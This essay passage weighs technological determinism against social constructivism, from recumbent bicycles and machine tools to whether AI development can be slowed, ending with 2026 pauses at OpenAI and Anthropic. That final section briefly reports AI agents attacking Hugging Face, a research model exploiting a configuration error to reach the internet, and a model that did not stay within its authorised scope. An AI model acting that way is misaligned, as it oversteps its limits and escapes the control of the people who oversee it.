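The recumbent, which the cyclist rides leaning back with the pedals in front, is a better case for the constructivists. It was a faster design than the upright bicycle, but it lost because cycling's international governing body had the authority to exclude it. In 1933 Francis Faure rode a recumbent farther in an hour than anyone had ridden an upright bicycle. The next year the governing body ruled that recumbents did not count as bicycles in its races.

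### Who should control the machine tool?

Employers and governments usually have more power over a technology than cyclists do. The historian David Noble studied one such case, the machine tools that cut metal into parts, in *Forces of Production* (1984).

After the Second World War, American engineers had two promising ways to automate these tools. In *record-playback*, a skilled machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the machine then repeated them. In *numerical control*, a programmer, usually in an office, described the part in numbers, and a tape of instructions based on those numbers guided the tool. Numerical control became the standard method.

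Noble gave several reasons. The US Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that a machinist could not easily cut by hand. It paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop numerical control, and after the institute demonstrated a machine in 1952, the Air Force paid for more than a hundred of them in its contractors' factories. Managers also liked the method because it took decisions about the work away from machinists, many of whom belonged to unions. Record-playback would have kept production dependent on machinists' skill.

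The ability to make complicated curves was a real technical advantage, whatever managers thought of unions. But many workshops made simpler parts, and record-playback might have served them more cheaply. Nobody invested enough in it to find out, which is the same problem Hooker raised about neglected ideas in AI. The principle was sound, as manufacturers later sold painting robots that learned by recording a skilled painter's movements.

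Numerical control gave managers less than they had hoped for. Tools wore down, pieces of metal varied and programs contained mistakes, so factories still needed skilled people beside the machines. Noble's case counts against the determinist claims that machines are chosen on technical merit and that the chosen machine determines who holds the skill.

Competition changed the outcome again. From the 1970s, cheap microprocessors made it practical to write programs at the machine itself. Japanese firms sold simple computer-controlled tools to small workshops, and American manufacturers lost much of their market. Record-playback did not return, but firms that had designed for large military customers lost business because of that choice.

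### Are the right people in the story?

In a 1993 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner objected that constructivism explained where technologies came from but neglected their consequences for people's lives. He also asked who decides which groups are relevant. A historian who looks for the groups that argued over a design will miss people who had no chance to take part.

The machinists Noble wrote about had almost no part in the Air Force's decisions, so a study of the negotiations could have left them out. Noble included them because he asked who stood to lose.

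Some scholars close to constructivism share part of this concern. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* explains that Pinch and Bijker planned a final stage of analysis to connect closure to the wider society. *The Social Construction of Technology* tries to supply more of this analysis by borrowing ideas about structure from political economy and the sociology of organisations. For the recumbent, for example, such an analysis would examine how one body came to control racing and why manufacturers followed its rules.

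Winner also complained in a later essay that constructivist ideas "seem distinctly impotent" when applied to present choices, though he granted that they help historians to reconstruct past ones. The historian G. Pascal Zachary quotes this complaint in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) and thinks little has changed. Most scholars believe that society shapes technology, while politicians and engineers still describe AI as a force that acts on society from outside.

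Winner is right that hindsight makes the method easier. A historian of the bicycle knows which arguments to follow because the diamond-shaped frame won. Constructivists can still be useful before the outcome is known, by pointing out options that participants have stopped considering. They may also show that some questions are badly posed, as *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* suggests. For example, anyone who asks how the bicycle affected society in 1880 has to say whether they mean the bicycle as young athletes saw it or as everyone else did.

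### How competition could limit free choices

Dafoe thinks determinists and constructivists can both be right. His theory, *military–economic adaptationism*, allows people to choose technologies for any reason at all, and then asks what happens to groups that choose badly:

1. Groups such as states and firms adopt different technologies and ways of organising themselves, for reasons that may include religion, politics and taste.
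2. Some of these choices bring more wealth or military power than others.
3. The groups compete for territory, customers and resources.
4. A group that forgoes an advantageous technology tends to lose. Rivals conquer it, take its markets or frighten it into adopting the technology.
5. In the long run, most surviving groups therefore have the technology, even though no law of nature compelled any of them to adopt it.

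Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, defends Marx with a similar argument. He says only that more advanced technology *increases the chance* that a society will survive. This caution is wise, because Song China had gunpowder weapons and printing, yet the Mongols completed their conquest of it in 1279.

The most important condition on Dafoe's theory is the scale of analysis. Suppose, as an invented example, that some states renounce a useful weapon. In each decade, a fixed share of those still holding out either lose their independence or change their minds:

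| Time since renouncing | Still holding out if 10% give way per decade | Still holding out if 1% give way per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 99% |
| 100 years | 35% | 90% |
| 300 years | 4% | 74% |

When competition is strong, a historian who studied one decade would find that nine in ten states kept to their choice, and could reasonably conclude that they were free to do so. A historian who compared the start and end of three centuries would find that almost every state had armed, and could reasonably conclude that they had little choice.

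With the weaker competition in the last column, most states are still unarmed after 300 years. Disarmament also matters. If 10% of the unarmed states armed each decade but 5% of the armed ones disarmed, the unarmed share would settle at about a third. The theory therefore works best when competition is strong, the technology's advantage is large, and rivals have no reliable way to give it up together.

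Japan faced weak competition and then strong competition. From the 1630s its rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, tightly restricted contact with foreigners. The country was at peace, and its gunmaking stagnated for two centuries without disaster. In 1853 an American naval squadron arrived and demanded access to its ports. By 1873 Japan had a new government, its first railway and a conscript army.

### Is this natural selection among societies?

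Dafoe's account resembles natural selection because societies vary, usually resemble their own past, and differ in how long they last and how much they expand. He treats this account as a special case of a broader theory, *sociotechnical selectionism*, in which designs could have to pass any kind of test. Cyclists' tastes could select a bicycle just as war selects a weapon, so the broader theory also covers constructivist accounts. But as with dog breeding, nobody can use it to predict a direction without knowing which test applies.

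Japan also shows where the comparison with biology weakens. The Japanese saw what had happened to weaker states, copied foreign technology and survived, rather than being conquered and replaced by a society that already had railways. In the Price equation, this change belongs in the transmission term because the same society altered its traits. A threat can thus make societies more alike without eliminating any of them.

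Historians have to find out who threatened whom, and with what, whether or not we call the process Darwinian. The political scientist Bagg argues that even if Darwinian principles apply to societies, that doesn't mean social scientists need to change their methods much.

A more serious danger is circularity. If we call a technology advantageous because the groups that used it survived, the claim that survivors have advantageous technology is true by definition. To avoid this, a researcher would have to measure the advantage beforehand, for instance by the range of a gun or the cost of a ton of steel, and then see which groups survived.

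Such measurements are difficult for the technologies that matter most. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the computer affect military strength broadly, indirectly and after a long delay. For example, a state that neglected electricity in 1890 would not have lost a war because of that in 1891. Long delays give groups more time to choose differently, and also make it harder for leaders to know which choice will eventually harm them.

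### Small choices and large constraints

The size of what one studies matters as well as the length of time. Hughes tells how Robert Fulton, who had introduced successful steamboats on the Hudson, tried to use similar boats on the Mississippi, with narrow, deep hulls and efficient low-pressure engines. But the Mississippi was shallow and muddy, and wood for fuel was cheap. By 1818, broad, shallow boats with less efficient but lighter high-pressure engines had replaced Fulton's.

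Hughes concludes that there is no single best steamboat. That is true, but the case also supports Dafoe's argument. Fulton was free to build a boat unsuited to the river, but competition removed it within a few years. Someone who knew the depth of the water and the price of wood could have predicted much of the result.

Military competition sometimes leaves more room for choice. Hughes cites the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of American missile guidance during the Cold War. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued the greatest possible accuracy, partly because it was good at solving such problems. Other laboratories gave more weight to reliability and cost. Rivalry with the Soviet Union pushed the United States to build guided missiles, but it did not determine whether designers should put accuracy, reliability or cost first.

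The nomological claim has the least support of the determinist claims, since London, Chicago and Tokugawa Japan all did different things with the technology available to them. Heilbroner's fixed order holds up as a list of prerequisites, which forecasters can use to rule out some futures but not to pick one. Momentum holds up as a claim about how hard it is to change direction. Dafoe's claim is the most useful for forecasting, provided that forecasters apply it to broad capabilities over long periods and show that rivals would punish a group for going without them.

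That last point is hard to establish because leaders respond to the competition they believe they face. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. According to Technology and Society, the letter helped start the American project to build the bomb before Germany did. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. With better information about a rival, a government might therefore find that it has more choices than it thought.

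## Is the course of AI already settled?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the company Mechanize, argue in *The future of AI is already written* that people have almost no choice about where AI is heading. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in the water. The valley floor represents an economy where machines do virtually every job.

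Mechanize stands to gain if others accept this argument. According to its launch announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, the company develops virtual work environments (simulated workplaces) for training AI agents. Besiroglu told the New York Times that he wants to automate the whole economy "as fast as possible", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job ‘as Fast as Possible’*. The 2025 essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. An engineer who has doubts about automating everyone's job will find it easier to apply if she believes that somebody else would do it anyway. This incentive is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

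### From physical limits to full automation

The argument runs as follows:

1. Every invention depends on earlier ones, so physical constraints limit what people can build at any time.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon makes the invention, and separate societies arrive at much the same solutions.
3. Governments can hold back a technology that has good substitutes, but not one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.
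4. AI offers such advantages, because a machine could in principle perform any task. A nation that refused it would quickly fall behind.
5. In the long run, systems that replace workers will outcompete tools that help them.
6. Full automation will therefore come, and people can only choose whether to hasten it or wait for others to do it.

Barnett and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order and manner, whatever anyone chooses now. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this, since the order of inventions could vary a great deal and still lead to full automation. They weaken the claim by allowing that people may be able to delay a powerful technology or regulate its use.

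Most of the dispute is about whether people can choose the order and manner in which technologies are developed. Luke Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, accepts that nobody could have invented the internet before the industrial revolution. But he sees no reason why tools for attacking computers must come before tools for defending them. If people can choose which to build first, that choice is important even if both will inevitably be built.

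### How soon does invention follow?

Barnett and colleagues rely partly on simultaneous inventions, such as the aluminium smelting process that an American and a Frenchman discovered separately in 1886. As the lottery example showed, chance alone could produce many such pairs. Their evidence from AI is that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

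Other inventions took far longer. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930, so lack of demand doesn't explain the delay. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. These gaps are hard to reconcile with the claim that inventions quickly follow their prerequisites.

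A determinist could answer that modern companies search for profitable inventions much more thoroughly than medieval weavers did. That is surely true of AI companies today, but it was less true when the field was small. Drago notes that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no financial return, and that Google published the design behind today's language models instead of keeping it secret. He thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that estimate, because another company might have made the same advances a few years later.

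The evidence from isolated societies is also weaker than it looks. Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently, but the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and not on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that a wheelbarrow doesn't need one. Perhaps wheels were less useful on their terrain. If so, the best solution depends on local conditions, and societies in different conditions need not converge.

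Drago's most serious objection is that no evidence could count against the theory. If people don't develop a possible technology, a determinist can always say that its advantages were not decisive or that people will develop it later. Barnett and colleagues could answer this by saying in advance which technologies are decisive and when they will arrive. They name full automation but give no date, so their forecast can never be proven wrong.

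### Stopping is only one way to steer

People who say that nobody can stop AI often conclude that nobody can steer it. But people can change a technology's course in at least four ways:

| | What changes | Example | Do Barnett and colleagues think it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Nobody builds the technology | Human cloning, so far | Not if it gives quick, overwhelming advantages |
| Delaying | People build it later | Vaccines held up by bans on trials | Yes, perhaps |
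| Reordering | One technology comes before another | Defences before the weapons they stop | No, not by much |
| Redesigning | People meet the same need in another way | Electricity from sunlight instead of coal | No, not by much |

Solar power is Drago's main example of successful steering. Governments subsidised it for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and manufacturers learned to make panels more cheaply as they produced more of them. Barnett and colleagues could reply that nobody gave up electricity, which supports their view that people don't renounce a very useful capability. Both points are right, because society kept electricity but changed how it was generated, which matters a great deal to the climate.

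Delaying one technology can also change which of two arrives first. Suppose a dangerous AI capability is four years away and a reliable defence against it is five years away. Delaying the capability by six weeks would still leave the world undefended for more than ten months. Delaying it by eighteen months would put the defence first by six months, even though the capability would still arrive. This works only if research on the defence continues during the delay.

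Grace counts three things as slowing down AI: making progress slower in general, moving effort from risky work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong evidence that they are safe. The policy researcher Miles Brundage objected in a comment on her essay that these proposals differ and are not all about slowing down. The difference matters because a company that moves engineers from building stronger models to testing them may change the order of developments without reducing the total amount of research.

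Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, suggests in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity, which does not currently act as a single, well-coordinated agent, could become better at coordinating, perhaps with AI's help. Past failures to control technology would then be a poor guide to how well people could control it later. Kulveit describes this as a race between those who build tools for coordination and those who automate labour, so he doesn't assume that better coordination will arrive in time.

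### Must machines replace workers?

Barnett and colleagues use room cleaning to illustrate their case for full automation. A vacuum cleaner helps a human cleaner, but someone still has to be in the room. If robots could do the whole job, a thousand of them could clean a thousand rooms at once without any human workers.

Whether anyone would buy the robots depends on what they cost. Suppose a cleaner costs $160 a day and cleans 16 rooms, or $10 a room. Better equipment for another $20 a day lets her clean 30 rooms, at $6 a room. A robot that cleans 20 rooms a day would be cheaper than the equipped cleaner at $60 a day ($3 a room) but more expensive at $200 a day ($10 a room). So a machine that can do a job won't necessarily replace the worker. Barnett and colleagues expect robots to replace workers eventually, which is plausible if robots keep getting cheaper and wages don't fall with them.

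Laws, as well as costs, help determine how AI is used. A law that requires a doctor to sign every prescription creates work for doctors even if software could choose the drugs more cheaply. Such a law might lead to deaths, and competition from countries without it might eventually lead to its repeal. But its effects could easily last for decades, long enough to span a person's whole career.

Drago thinks tools that assist people could stay competitive for longer than Mechanize expects. As companies automate jobs, millions of people will want tools that help them remain employable, and this large market could make the tools improve faster. He proposes AI models that each learn one person's knowledge and act on that person's behalf. He has a commercial interest in this idea because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which works on such models. He admits that the market would shrink if too many people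 lost their incomes first. His alternative is therefore most likely to succeed if people invest in it early.

### A determinist who expects things to go badly

A person can accept much of the argument for inevitability and still object to hurrying. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, agrees that technology does a lot to shape society. Growing rice, for example, requires irrigation that many households must manage together, whereas a family can grow wheat on its own. Societies that farmed with ploughs, which reward physical strength, became more patriarchal than those that used hoes.

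Keller worries that AI could remove governments' need for their citizens' work. In countries that live off oil or minerals, rulers often pay more attention to controlling the resource than to treating people well, and full automation could put every government in that position. Determinists should worry about this more than other people do, because they have less faith that good intentions would change the result.

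Barnett and colleagues spend much less space arguing that automation would be good than that it is inevitable. They mention longer lives, an end to chronic pain and an age of invention. Yet Drago points out that earlier in 2025 Barnett put the chance that human wages will fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These views are compatible, because people can have an income without earning a wage. In a comment under Kulveit's post, Barnett listed dividends, welfare payments, charity and help from relatives as other sources of income, and thought that great abundance would make it easy to support everyone.

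That answers the worry about whether there will be enough for everyone, but not Keller's worry about who will decide. Mechanize points out that rich countries already redistribute income on a large scale. But they do so while the recipients can vote, strike and refuse to fight. To know whether redistribution would survive full automation, we would need evidence from societies where most people had lost the power to withhold their work. Drago thinks oil states provide some, and most of it is discouraging.

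Keller also argues that even if the destination is fixed, how we get there matters. Keller thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent. A commenter on Kulveit's post makes the same point with a car that can stop either by braking or by hitting a wall. Keller thinks slowing down also does harm, since some people will die while waiting for safer cars and better medicine. The choice between speeding up AI and waiting therefore matters, even if Barnett and colleagues are right that it is the only choice left.

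### Technologies that people left alone

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas collects cases in which people delayed or abandoned promising technologies, often when many people at the time thought them inevitable. They include:

- Between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began, most of which they later abandoned.
- Edward Teller's plans for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.
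- Radiological weapons, or "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up.
- An early Soviet version of the internet, which a committee cancelled.
- Mechanical sawmills in England, which investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

People remember the weapons that arms control failed to prevent much better than the ones that nobody built, so Maas thinks we underestimate how common restraint is. That may be right, but some of his cases are much weaker evidence than others. Investors who misunderstood the law were not exercising restraint, although their mistake shows that a useful machine can go unused for centuries. In some other cases, the technology may have been too expensive or unlikely to work. Maas has said that many of the roughly 160 candidates on his list need further study. In *The History, Epistemology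 and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, another version of the same essay, he adds that he does not yet think restraint is the right strategy for AI.

Grace has gathered cases in which concern about safety or ethics held back something valuable. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work. Countries with very different cultures have avoided cloning people or editing their genes without explicitly agreeing to do so. Authorities in China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

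Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has tried to define such cases more carefully in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It defines a resisted temptation as a case in which somebody could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. This excludes a company that drops a product because it would lose money, but includes one that drops a profitable product because it would poison strangers.

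### Were the rewards too small?

Barnett and colleagues answer many of these cases well. They argue that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country a competitive advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. Countries that restricted nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead. Where a technology had no substitute, as with nuclear weapons, several countries built it despite international pressure. They add that the US government's attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

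One apparent counterexample is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, such as by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But most of that value would go to the world at large, and whoever paid for the project could keep only a small part of it. The reward that matters for restraint is the one the decision-maker can collect. In AI that reward is large, and it comes quickly because a company can start charging customers as soon as it releases a model.

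Maas largely agrees. In his view, restraint was easier when a technology took many years of work to earn any money, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. The first two conditions hardly apply to AI, and the third applies less than it did to some earlier technologies.

Still, as with lists of simultaneous inventions, neither side's list shows how often restraint succeeds when the reward is large. Barnett and colleagues picked failures, such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded. A commenter on Kulveit's post offers a counterexample: China kept silk-making from spreading west for centuries, although foreigners had good reason to want the secret.

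### When does a rival's progress force you to race?

People who expect restraint to fail usually argue that rivals will go ahead. This is Dafoe's mechanism, and Hendrycks relies on it too. Grace uses a simple game to show that the pressure to go ahead depends on how dangerous the players think the technology is.

Two players each have 10 units of wealth and decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit. If only one player builds, and nothing goes wrong, that player takes the other's 10 units. If anyone builds, there is also some chance of a catastrophe in which both players lose their 10 units. If neither builds, nothing changes and both score zero. The other average results for one player, whom we can call Alice, are:

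| Chance of catastrophe | Only Alice builds | Both build | Only her rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

With these numbers, Alice does better by building if the risk of catastrophe is below 45% and by holding back if it is above 90%, regardless of what her rival does. Between those levels, such as at 50%, she does better by making the same choice as her rival.

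Grace made up the payoffs, so the percentages don't apply to real AI companies. More generally, economic incentives depend partly on what people believe, so they are not fixed by physics. Convincing evidence of danger could change those incentives without any treaty.

Disagreement about the risk makes this harder. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of catastrophe is 60% and her rival thinks it is 10%. The rival will build whatever Alice does. Alice then expects to lose 7 units if she builds and 10 if she doesn't, so she builds too, although she would much rather that neither did. One company that is confident the risk is low could therefore start a race that all the others consider reckless.

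### Pressure to keep going in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). This is good evidence for Barnett and colleagues, because a company that took the risks seriously decided it could not promise to stop alone. However, it shows only that Anthropic weakened a promise, not that it abandoned a pause already under way.

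The American government has also been reluctant to slow down. President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, September 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*). A few days later he promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, September 2026, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*). His position matters because a government could make all American companies slow down together, which would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down alone. But Trump's refusal is a choice, and another president could choose differently.

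### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies nevertheless slowed some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI said that the stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

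Even then, OpenAI was thinking about competition. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, describing an "incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar progress elsewhere.

In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company paused training of its most capable models, strengthened its defences and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Withholding a model from customers costs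 more than pausing training for a few days, but the company still has the model and can use what it learned from building it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices made by developers and the societies that govern them.

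He also announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and improve its behaviour. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, while smaller research projects continued. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed that of humans.

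Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it, unless its rivals slowed down too. Google does not seem to have slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

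Others doubt that Anthropic gave up much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original schedule or see when training begins. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November. It had already mentioned the delay to investors in October, before it sold shares to the public. That disclosure is some evidence that the delay is genuine, because a false statement to investors could bring legal trouble, but it doesn't show how much work the delay prevented.

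Mowshowitz makes a different criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes that competing for the lead will let it set an example for other companies, but Mowshowitz replies that its efforts also push them to go faster. If he is right, Anthropic helps create the pressure it cites as a reason for not stopping alone.

### How a speed limit would work

Amodei wants Congress to turn some of these voluntary steps into law. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, with an exception for safety work. His most unusual proposal would legally require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

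A waiting period limits how many times a year this cycle can repeat. If each model has to wait before it helps to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. The rule would make little difference to a company that takes a year to develop a model, but it would matter much more if AI could design a successor in a week, since the wait would then take up most of the cycle.

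The limit would not cap how much better each generation could be, and developers could keep using older models in the meantime. They might also describe research on stronger models as safety work. Still, such a law would change how people develop AI and could last much longer than a single pause. It would apply to all American companies, but not to Chinese ones.

### What a short pause can prove

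The strictest determinist would say that nobody could have changed even the date of a training run. The pauses refute this if the companies could have continued and chose not to. But Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible. Their main claim is about where development ends up, not when it gets there, so six weeks of restraint are no evidence against it. As in the example of states that renounced a weapon, nearly everyone can appear free to hold back for a short period, even if few can do so for long.

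A pause that lasted after a rival had overtaken the company would be much stronger evidence of choice. So would a law that slowed all the leading developers for years, or proof that a delay had allowed a defence to arrive before the danger it was meant to stop. If companies instead ended their pauses as soon as a competitor caught up, that would support Barnett and colleagues' argument.

They could also argue that the pauses were never free choices, because the companies were only protecting themselves from lawsuits, stolen weights and angry customers. That may be partly true, but it means economic incentives sometimes favour slowing down, and governments can strengthen those incentives by making companies pay for the damage their systems do.
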